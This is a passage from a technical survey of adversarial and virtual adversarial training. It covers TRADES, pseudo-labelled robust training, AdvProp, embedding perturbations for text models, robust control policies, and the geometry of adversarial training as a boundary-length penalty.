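VAT's penalty works on any differentiable model that outputs probabilities. Researchers have therefore used it, or a similar one, to defend image classifiers against attack, raise accuracy on large image collections, train language models, and stabilise the policies that control simulated robots. The table shows how these uses differ.

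| Setting | What the perturbation changes | How training finds it | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on images | Pixels | One power iteration | Model's own prediction | Clean accuracy |
| Robust classifiers | Pixels | About ten gradient steps | Model's own prediction or a pseudo-label | Robust accuracy |
| Large image classifiers | Pixels | One to seven gradient steps | True label | Clean accuracy |
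| Text classifiers | Word vectors | One gradient | True label or own prediction | Clean accuracy |
| Control policies | Observations | Bounds on the network's output | Policy's own action probabilities | Reward under attack |

### Robust classifiers

An attacker succeeds on a test input if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but the decision boundary passes within the perturbation radius. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this to split the robust error in two:

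$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the ordinary test error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{KL}\big(p(y|x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+\delta,\theta)\big)\Big].$$

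The penalty is almost the same as the LDS. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution and every classifier.

TRADES differs from VAT mainly in how it searches for the perturbation. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so TRADES first adds a tiny amount of random noise. It then takes ten steps, each moving every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that raises the divergence, and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The first step does nearly what VAT does, because the gradient just off the clean image is proportional to $Hd$, the product that power iteration uses. The other nine use the gradient of the actual divergence further from the clean image, where the curvature at the clean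 image no longer reliably describes how the divergence changes.

A regulariser can still work if its perturbation misses the worst direction, but a defence remains vulnerable to any attack its search missed. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) measured the difference by keeping VAT's loss but replacing its search with a multi-step attack. This raised robust accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on SVHN.

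On CIFAR-10, with a radius of about 8/255 and $\alpha = 6$, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 47.0% under a similar attack. TRADES therefore had a lower boundary error (28.3%, compared with 40.3%) and a slightly higher natural error (15.1%, compared with 12.7%). Some of this advantage came from the network and the training details. When Uesato and colleagues repeated standard adversarial training on a network as deep as the one used for TRADES, it reached a robust accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 57.1% for TRADES.

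The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two errors. On a smaller network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty that used Gaussian noise in place of the attack. Its robust accuracy was 0.15%, and a network trained with a penalty on the input gradient had 0%. Both had a clean accuracy close to the 95.3% from ordinary training, so the penalties may have been too weak.

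Random noise can provide a defence if it is large and the classifier also uses it at test time. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no L2 perturbation below a certain length changes that label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained such a classifier using noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, which has length 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. Its guaranteed accuracy was 63.8% against perturbations of length 0.435, about a thirtieth of the length of the noise.

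In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to increase the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation fails to fool the classifier, a goal between average and worst-case robustness. Their method samples small, damaging perturbations, then gives the least weight to the most extreme ones.

### Robust training with unlabelled images

Robustness needs more training data than clean accuracy does, but the TRADES penalty needs no labels, so the extra data might be unlabelled. Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, choosing for each class the 50,000 that a classifier most confidently assigned to it. They used an ordinary network with 96% test accuracy to pseudo-label these images, then trained a new network on them and CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images with the TRADES loss. The table compares this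 with three alternatives at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with its penalty also on unlabelled images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| TRADES, with pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training, with pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Pseudo-labels added seven points of robust accuracy and nearly five of clean accuracy. Network size does not explain these gains, because the TRADES network trained without unlabelled images was slightly larger.

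The method in the second row is the closest to VAT, since its only target for an unlabelled image is the network's current prediction. It gained just one point. Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons. The pseudo-labels are mostly correct, so they provide a direct training signal, and a network in robust training never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its own predictions are poor targets. Entropy minimisation, which had helped VAT, reduced robust accuracy. On a smaller network, accuracy fell from 53.6% without it to 43.4% at a weight of 0.6 and 15.4% at a weight of 3.

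On SVHN, adding 531,000 unlabelled images to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% at a radius of 4/255. Training with the true labels of the added images gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images rather than their labels.

Uesato and colleagues found a similar result with far fewer labels. They combined pseudo-labels with a VAT-style penalty and trained on 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 32.5% for the best method without the unlabelled images and 55.5% when all the images were labelled. In another experiment, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of methods using only labelled images, even though 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

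A simple model shows why wrong labels can do so little harm. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, are $\mu$ and $-\mu$ plus Gaussian noise. One way to estimate $\mu$ is to multiply each input by its label and average the results. If a third of the labels are wrong, a third of the terms contribute $-\mu$ instead of $\mu$, and the average is roughly $\mu/3$. This vector is shorter than $\mu$ but points in nearly the same direction, which alone determines the boundary. More unlabelled inputs average out the noise that would otherwise tilt the boundary. For this model, Uesato and colleagues proved that a single labelled example is enough if the number of unlabelled ones is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. A known supervised method needs the same number of labelled examples, up to a constant factor.

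The gain on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. With 200,000 images from the web collection and a network of the same size, Uesato and colleagues improved on TRADES by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack but by only 0.8 points, from 52.6% to 53.4%, under a stronger one. A network three times as deep reached 56.3% under the stronger attack. Their comparison includes no network of that depth trained without the web images, so part of the improvement may come from the added depth. The seven-point gain of Carmon and colleagues might also shrink under a stronger attack.

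More images did not always help either. The robust accuracy of Uesato and colleagues' model fell to 49.0% with 500,000 web images, which they attribute to images outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues had trained their selection classifier to recognise such images as an eleventh class, which may be why 500,000 images helped their model. In their tests, robust accuracy still improved when only half of the unlabelled images were relevant.

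### Accuracy on large image collections

Before 2019, adversarial training had lowered test error mainly on small datasets such as MNIST or when most of the images had no labels. On ImageNet it usually reduced accuracy on unmodified images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, traced much of this drop to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images.

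Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones. A normalisation layer shared by both kinds subtracts about 1 from each, which is wrong for both. It still subtracts about 1 at test time, when all the images are clean. AdvProp avoids this by giving adversarial images their own normalisation layers, while sharing all the other weights. Each training step adds the loss on clean images to the loss on adversarial ones, and AdvProp discards the additional layers before testing. Unlike VAT, it uses the true label to find the perturbation and to compute the loss.

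An earlier open-source implementation of VAT went a step in this direction by not updating its batch normalisation statistics on perturbed images. Carmon and colleagues tried this in their VAT-style robust training and saw no effect on the result.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. It raised B7's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%. Adversarial training on the same mixture of images with shared normalisation already reached 85.1%, so separate normalisation layers hardly mattered for this network. They mattered more for smaller networks and for another family, ResNet. On the 152-layer ResNet, shared normalisation lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) also reported a gain of 0.8 points, on a 50-layer ResNet.

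AdvProp helped larger networks more. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for those larger than B4. One would expect this from a regulariser, because larger networks have more capacity to overfit, and the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues showed the same pattern. Larger networks also did best with larger perturbations. B0 was most accurate when each pixel could change by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas B7's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 85.3% as that limit increased from 1 to 6.

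Strong augmentation had overtaken VAT in semi-supervised learning, but on ImageNet augmentation and adversarial perturbation complemented each other. Compared with basic image preparation, AutoAugment, a learned set of changes such as rotation and shearing, improved B7 by 0.5 points. AdvProp improved it by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2. For small networks, AutoAugment worked better than AdvProp.

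The gains were larger on unusual images. B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on natural photographs chosen because classifiers often mislabel them, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images whose textures had been replaced. On the second set, B7 reached 25.1% when clean and adversarial images shared normalisation layers, so most of the improvement came from the adversarial images and the rest from the separate layers. All the perturbations that Xie and colleagues compared followed the gradient, so their results don't show how much random noise with its own normalisation would help.

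### Text

Words are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. Language models first turn each word or word fragment into a vector called an embedding, and Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed these vectors instead. A perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to a real word, so the method is a regulariser rather than a direct defence against someone who edits the text.

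Training can also change the scale of embeddings, unlike that of pixels. It could make the embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed length no longer matters, as with the hidden layers of the maxout network. Normalising the embeddings to mean zero and variance one prevents this.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tested the method on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model must classify as positive or negative. VAT had an error of 5.91%, about equal to the best published result. Every adversarial method had a lower error than every method that used random perturbations. With VAT, the loss on test reviews stayed low throughout training, while the other methods began to overfit.

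The word embeddings also changed. Ordinary training places words such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in the same grammatical positions. After adversarial or virtual adversarial training, "bad" was no longer among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". A small perturbation that moves one word towards the other would change the predicted sentiment, so the penalty is lower when the words are farther apart.

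*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the perturbation to directions that lead towards other words in the vocabulary, so that a person can interpret it. Two methods from 2019 brought embedding perturbations to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models for specific tasks. FreeLB takes several gradient steps to find the perturbation and also uses each step to update the model. SMART penalises the change in the model's prediction, as VAT does, and limits how far each update can move the predictions.

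For large language models, random noise has attracted more attention. NEFTune adds it to the embeddings during fine-tuning. According to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026), this raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval from 29.8% to 64.7%. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. Such a large gain is surprising if noise acts only by smoothing, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has only a small component along the sensitive directions. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports gains from random noise inside the network, but they depended on choosing the noise level and layers carefully.

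*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) compares NEFTune with an adversarial method by training the DeBERTa-v3 model on only 500 examples from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over five runs.

| Fine-tuning | Clean text | Deleted characters | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.0% | 51.6% | 49.3% |
| NEFTune | 55.0% | 51.5% | 48.9% |
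| Adversarial | 57.8% | 54.1% | 51.7% |

Random noise made almost no difference, while the adversarial method gained two to three points in every column, including on clean text. This agrees with the IMDB result, but it is a weaker test of whether the worst direction matters, because the adversarial method trains on several altered variants of each example and that variety may account for some of the gain. The result does not contradict NEFTune's score on AlpacaEval, which depends on whether a judge likes the answers, not only on whether they are correct.

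### Control policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ takes an observation $s$, such as the joint angles of a robot, and gives a probability for each action $a$. Sensor noise or an attacker may alter the observation. Nobody labels the correct action, so a penalty that compares the policy with itself is a natural choice. The state-adversarial regulariser (SA-Reg) penalises

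$$\mathbb{E}_s\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big),$$

averaged over the states that the agent visits. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. In practice, training uses a bound on it in terms of the KL divergence, which makes the penalty very similar to the LDS.

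To estimate the maximum, SA-Reg computes lower and upper limits on the network's output that hold for every permitted observation, instead of following gradients. The resulting penalty may be larger than the true maximum, but it accounts for every damaging perturbation, whereas a gradient search can miss some.

A wrong action also affects what happens afterwards, because it takes the agent to states that it would not otherwise have visited. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total damage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its value, and let $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ be the policy under the worst attack. Then

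$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, in a single step. This corrects the constant in the original SA-Reg bound and replaces a maximum over all states with the average that training actually uses.

The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front is 20,000. The total reward must lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200, and the bound already reaches 200 when the average distance is 0.01. The bound therefore explains why the penalty should help, but it rarely guarantees much about a real policy.

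Andam and colleagues derived similar bounds for two other methods. Radial minimises the ordinary training loss under a worst-case policy, and WocaR-RL favours actions that still earn a good reward under attack. Each bound is the method's own objective plus the SA-Reg penalty, which may explain why adding SA-Reg to either method had improved robustness in earlier work.

They also changed how training sets the weight of the penalty. In VAT and TRADES, the user chooses a fixed $\alpha$. Andam and colleagues instead choose the largest loss of reward they will accept, for example 20% of the current total, and maximise reward subject to that limit. If $C$ is the estimated bound on the loss and $\Delta$ the limit, the weight changes after each round of training according to

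$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \nu\,(C-\Delta)\big),$$

where $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy is too fragile and falls once it is robust enough. To make training work, they drop some terms of the bound, estimate its constants from observed rewards, and rescale the gradient of the penalty to match that of the reward. The limit is therefore a target that the final policy may miss.

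They tested the methods on three simulated robots, training 2,328 attackers against each policy. The table shows the total reward without an attack, and then the lowest result among three types of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL and SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| SA-Reg, fixed weight | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
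| SA-Reg, learned weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial and SA-Reg, fixed weight | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| Radial and SA-Reg, learned weight | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

On two of the robots, WocaR-RL failed almost completely under attack, but with SA-Reg added it lost only a little reward. Adding SA-Reg also lowered the reward without an attack somewhat. Learning the weight helped SA-Reg greatly on Walker2d and moderately on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, it slightly lowered the reward under attack and reduced the reward without one by more than a third. Results on Walker2d varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 1,300 to 1,800 for SA-Reg with a learned weight. For every method, the table shows the policy that did best under attack among those the researchers tested in full, so a typical training run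 would probably do worse.

Even when the weight is learned, the user still has to choose a limit. A limit of 20% gave the most consistent results across the three robots. A stricter limit of 10% should have produced more robust policies, but on HalfCheetah it reduced the reward of the Radial variant under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888.

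## Adversarial training as a limit on the length of the decision boundary

For a classifier that returns only a class, without a probability, the penalty in adversarial training is roughly the length of the decision boundary, weighted by the density of the data around it. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) proved this for two classes in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. Their formula is exact at every perturbation radius, while the dual-norm penalty on a network's input gradient is an approximation for small radii.

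### Splitting the adversarial risk

Call the labels 0 and 1. Let $R$ be the region of input space that the classifier labels 1, and $R^c$ the rest. For any set $S$, let $\rho_0(S)$ be the probability that a random example has label 0 and lies in $S$, and define $\rho_1(S)$ in the same way for label 1. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average, the risk, is the error rate $\rho_0(R)+\rho_1(R^c)$.

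Suppose an attacker can move each input by any distance less than $\epsilon$. The adversarial risk then splits into the natural and boundary errors of Zhang and colleagues. An example with label 0 adds to the boundary error if it lies outside $R$ but closer than $\epsilon$ to it, and one with label 1 if it lies inside $R$ but closer than $\epsilon$ to $R^c$. The adversarial risk is therefore

$$\underbrace{\rho_0(R)+\rho_1(R^c)}_{\text{ordinary risk}} + \underbrace{\rho_0(\{x\in R^c: \text{dist}(x,R)<\epsilon\})}_{\text{outer strip}} + \underbrace{\rho_1(\{x\in R: \text{dist}(x,R^c)<\epsilon\})}_{\text{inner strip}} .$$

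The last two terms measure how much correctly classified data lies in two strips along the boundary, each of width $\epsilon$. Bungert and colleagues define the nonlocal perimeter $\text{Per}_\epsilon(R)$ as the sum of these two terms divided by $\epsilon$, which gives

$$\text{adversarial risk} = \text{ordinary risk} + \epsilon\,\text{Per}_\epsilon(R).$$

The new idea is to interpret the boundary error as a length. A strip of width $\epsilon$ along a curve has an area of about $\epsilon$ times the curve's length, so dividing the area by $\epsilon$ gives the length. The boundary error measures the amount of data in the strip rather than its area, so a stretch of boundary through an empty region adds nothing to the error.

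Distance to the boundary is measured in the attacker's norm. Under an L-infinity attack, adversarial training penalises a diagonal boundary $\sqrt2$ times as much per unit of length as one parallel to an axis, because changing both coordinates by $\epsilon$ can move a point a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ perpendicular to the diagonal.

The perimeter is "nonlocal" because it depends on everything within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The ordinary length of a curve is the sum of the lengths of its pieces. The nonlocal perimeter can't be added up this way, because the strips around two nearby stretches can overlap, and data in the overlap counts only once. The nonlocal perimeter can also be positive when the ordinary length is zero. For example, a region that consists of a single point has no length, but its outer strip is a full disc of radius $\epsilon$, since the attacker can push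 any example in that disc onto the point.

### A small island of the other label

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the plane. Every point in a disc of radius $a$ has label 1, and everything around it has label 0. Let $R$ be a disc of radius $r$ with the same centre. The table gives the losses for $a = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, divided by $\pi$ times the density of the data.

| Region labelled 1 | Ordinary mistakes | Outer strip | Inner strip | Total |
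|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disc, radius 0.10 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0036 | 0.0080 |
| Shrunken disc, radius 0.08 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.0064 |
| None | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The full disc makes no mistakes on unperturbed points, yet the shrunken disc has a lower adversarial risk. The shrunken disc misclassifies the island's outer ring, where an attacker could already cause errors with the full disc, but the attacker can no longer cause errors at any of the surrounding points.

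In general, if $a$ exceeds $2\epsilon$, the total for a disc with radius between $a-\epsilon$ and $a+\epsilon$ is

$$(r+\epsilon)^2-(r-\epsilon)^2 = 4r\epsilon ,$$

which is smallest at $r = a-\epsilon$. Discs smaller than that lose more of the island and gain nothing, and discs larger than $a+\epsilon$ do worse still. The best disc therefore costs $4\epsilon(a-\epsilon)$. Having no disc costs $a^2$, which is more by $(a-2\epsilon)^2$.

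If $a$ is less than $2\epsilon$, using a disc is no better than using none, because the attacker can reach every point of the island. When $a$ is between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, discs of radius up to $a-\epsilon$ do equally well but protect no examples. Bungert and colleagues proved that the adversarial problem always has a smallest and a largest solution. Among these options, the smallest solution is no disc.

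Allowing other shapes would not help. Bungert and colleagues consider two examples with different labels, at −1 and 1 on a line. If $\epsilon$ is greater than 1, the attacker can move both to the same place, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. On the island, we can pair each point less than $2\epsilon$ from the edge with its own point outside, less than $2\epsilon$ from it. The attacker can move both points to their midpoint, so every classifier gets at least one point per pair wrong. With $a = 0.1$, the pairs include all the island's points between radius 0.06 and 0.10. These amount to 0.0064, which is exactly the adversarial error of the shrunken disc.

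The calculation does not depend on why the island has a different label. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.02$ removes an island of radius 0.03 whether it is a cluster of labelling mistakes or a rare but genuine group, such as sevens with a bar through the stem. The error on correctly labelled test data falls in the first case and rises in the second.

Larger genuine islands also shrink, and the disc of radius 0.1 loses 36% of its area. The threshold of $2\epsilon$ is the same in any number of dimensions, but in ten dimensions the shrunken ball leaves out 89% of the island's volume. A gap around an island can preserve it equally well whether it is a genuine rare group or a mislabelled one. If no example of the other label lies within $2\epsilon$ of the island, the boundary can run through the middle of the gap without penalty.

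### What happens as the radius shrinks

As $\epsilon$ tends to zero, the best radius $a-\epsilon$ grows back to $a$, so the best classifier keeps even the smallest island. The perimeter then only affects the choice between classifiers with the same ordinary risk. Such ties occur where both labels are equally likely, since the boundary can run anywhere in that zone without affecting the error rate.

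Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved that adversarial training breaks these ties in favour of the shortest boundary. For any sequence of radii tending to zero, with a best robust classifier for each, some subsequence of the classifiers converges to one with the lowest possible ordinary risk and, among all such classifiers, the least perimeter. If the densities of the two classes are continuous, this perimeter is the boundary's length weighted by the total density of the data, so minimising it favours boundaries in sparse regions, as the VAT penalty does.

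*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with points in the plane, including a region where more than one classifier is optimal. Ordinary training fitted the individual points in that region and produced a boundary that oscillated wildly. L-infinity adversarial training produced a short boundary with stretches parallel to the axes.

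The theorem of Bungert and Stinson requires the data to fill a bounded region. The class densities must be bounded and not oscillate too much, although they may jump. The total density must stay above a fixed positive value everywhere, which rules out an empty gap between the classes. It must also be possible to approximate the least-perimeter classifier by regions whose nonlocal perimeters approach the limiting value, while the area in which they differ from the classifier shrinks faster than $\epsilon$. This holds if the classifier's boundary is sufficiently smooth and the densities are continuous.

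One of their examples shows why the last condition matters at a positive radius. The data lie on a line from −2 to 2. Between −1 and 1, each label has density 2/16. Only label 0 occurs to the left, with density 3/16, and only label 1 to the right, with density 5/16. Every boundary between −1 and 1 has an ordinary risk of 1/4. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 elsewhere, so if the theorem applied, the selected boundary would be −1. But the adversarial risk is $1/4 + 5\epsilon/16$ at −1 and only $1/4 + 4\epsilon/16$ at 0. To get the lower perimeter, the boundary would have to move a distance $\epsilon$ past −1, and the extra mistakes would add more risk than the lower perimeter removed.

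Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bounded how far adversarial training with radius $\epsilon$ can move the decision boundary. They proved that the best robust boundary stays within a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the best ordinary one if the latter may have corners, and within a constant times $\epsilon$ if it is smooth. They assume continuous densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. An earlier bound was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions, which is almost useless for images because the expression still equals 0.997 for the 784 pixels of MNIST and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The power of $\epsilon$ in the new bound does not depend on $d$, but the constant for smooth boundaries still grows in proportion to $d$.

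### Why curved boundaries move

Shifting a straight boundary between two equally dense classes by less than $\epsilon$ leaves the adversarial risk unchanged, because as many examples become vulnerable on one side as become safe on the other. Shrinking a circular boundary of radius $r$ makes examples safe along the outer edge of the vulnerable strip, at radius $r+\epsilon$, and makes others vulnerable along its inner edge, at radius $r-\epsilon$. The outer edge is longer, so shrinking the circle lowers the adversarial risk until that edge reaches the rim of the island.

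If the label probabilities change gradually instead of jumping, the boundary stops where the two effects balance. Let $\rho_0(x)$ and $\rho_1(x)$ now be the densities of the two classes, $\nu$ the unit vector that points straight out of $R$, and $\kappa$ the curvature of the boundary, which is $1/r$ for a circle. In the plane, the balance condition that Morris and colleagues use is

$$\rho_1(x-\epsilon\nu)\,(1-\kappa\epsilon) = \rho_0(x+\epsilon\nu)\,(1+\kappa\epsilon).$$

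Let $\rho = \rho_0+\rho_1$, and suppose that $\rho_1-\rho_0$ rises by $g$ per unit of distance into the region. Expanding the condition for small $\epsilon$ shows that the boundary moves inwards by about

$$\frac{\epsilon}{g}\left(\kappa\rho + \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\nu}\right).$$

The first term pulls each bend towards its inside, with a stronger pull on sharper bends. The second term moves the boundary away from the denser side. A large $g$, which means that the labels change abruptly, holds the boundary in place.

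The first term alone describes mean curvature flow, in which every point of a curve moves towards the inside of the bend at a speed proportional to the curvature. Bumps flatten out, and small closed loops shrink to a point and disappear. Bungert and Stinson regard adversarial training as a single step of this flow, with $\epsilon$ as the time step. They expected that repeating the step from each new boundary, with ever smaller $\epsilon$, would lead to a version of the flow weighted by the data density. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, credit two papers, from 2022 and 2024, with linking adversarial training to mean curvature flow.

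### Total variation and its dual form

The perimeter extends to classifiers that return a number $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 instead of a definite class. Bungert and colleagues define the adversarial total variation $\text{TV}_\epsilon(u)$ as the average amount, over the data, by which an attacker can raise $u$ at examples with label 0 or lower it at examples with label 1, divided by $\epsilon$. This equals the perimeter of the region where $u \ge t$, integrated over all thresholds $t$. If a classifier returns only 0 or 1, every threshold between them gives the same region, so the total variation is the nonlocal perimeter of that region.

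Total variation is a standard penalty for removing noise from images. It takes out small speckles, which have a long outline for their area, much as adversarial training takes out small islands. It is also convex, so the problem of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,|u(x)-y| + \epsilon\,\text{TV}_\epsilon(u)$$

has no local minima other than the global ones. Bungert and colleagues proved that one can recover a best robust classifier from any solution by applying a threshold. The convexity is in the function $u$, however, and disappears when $u$ is a neural network and training adjusts its weights.

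Even the convex problem is awkward to solve, because an example may not have a unique worst perturbation. When several perturbations are equally bad, the adversarial loss can have a kink, where it has no gradient. Standard training uses one of these perturbations without accounting for the missing gradient.

Bungert and Schmitt address this by letting the attacker move each example at random, using a probability distribution of its choice over the points within $\epsilon$. The largest average of $u$ under any such distribution equals the largest value of $u$ within $\epsilon$, so randomising gives the attacker no advantage. But once the distributions are fixed, the expression is linear in $u$, and the total variation is its maximum over all choices of distributions. The pairing argument for the island used one such choice, in which both members of each pair moved to their midpoint.

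For continuous $u$ on a closed, bounded region, the plans that attain the maximum give all the subgradients (which replace the gradient at a kink) of the total variation. For classifiers that may jump, Bungert and Schmitt could describe the subgradients only as limits. Image-denoising algorithms update the image and a dual variable in turn, and the new formula makes a similar method possible for adversarial training. Bungert and Schmitt leave developing that method to future work.

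### From the full distribution to a trained network

The geometric theory mostly assumes that the classifier can be any region and that the whole data distribution is known. The split also holds for a finite training set, but the strips then contain only training points. If all pairs of training points with different labels are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a boundary can pass between them and leave both strips empty. The training penalty is then zero, even if the boundary encloses every mislabelled point in its own region. A sufficiently flexible classifier can therefore memorise wrong labels without increasing its adversarial training loss.

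Closing the gaps takes an enormous amount of data. Morris and colleagues extended their bounds to finite samples, and for boundaries with corners they need roughly $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples. Ignoring constants, that is about $10^{1176}$ for MNIST images and $\epsilon = 0.1$, while the MNIST training set has 60,000. The finite-sample bounds also assume that both labels occur with positive density everywhere. Bungert and Stinson had called this condition unreasonable for classification because it means that the classes are completely mixed.

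Lunk and colleagues study a setting closer to practice, in which networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units are trained on $n$ examples with the total variation penalty and weight decay. As $n$ and the number of units grow and both penalties shrink at matching rates, the best networks approach a classifier that has the lowest possible risk and, among such classifiers, minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. One permitted choice is $n$ hidden units and a radius of $\epsilon = n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.027 for 50,000 examples. The theorem requires $(\log n)^{3/2}/(\epsilon\sqrt n)$ to tend to zero, but with 50,000 examples it is still 5.9.

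The penalised objective matches adversarial training exactly only for the 0-1 loss, and the proof does not cover deep networks. In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found that L-infinity adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the input gradient, even at radii small enough to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. This agrees with the predicted penalty but does not measure the boundary's length. The theorem also concerns networks that minimise or very nearly minimise the objective, and it is not known whether gradient descent finds them.

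## Why a decision boundary may lie too close to the data

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Two papers each propose a single fault that would explain why ordinary training leaves the boundary so close, and would produce both adversarial vulnerability and poor generalisation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier overfits by tilting its boundary until it runs almost alongside the data. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, argued that a training point stops pushing the boundary away soon after the classifier labels it correctly.

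### Objections to the linear explanation

The accepted explanation at the time, from Goodfellow and colleagues, was that small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in a linear score. Tanay and Griffin object that the score is itself a sum over the same $d$ inputs, so if the score also grows in proportion to $d$, the perturbation's effect relative to it stays the same.

They tested this with a linear support vector machine (SVM) that separated threes from sevens in MNIST. Enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels left the error rate at 2.7%. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel stayed at about 0.16. The perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes, although the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

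High dimension alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples, but it may still contribute. The experiment only enlarged images, which repeats the information already in their pixels. If the weights have mixed signs that do not match the image, the terms of the score mostly cancel, but an attacker can still change each pixel so that all the changes move the score in the same direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms grew with the number of pixels under these conditions.

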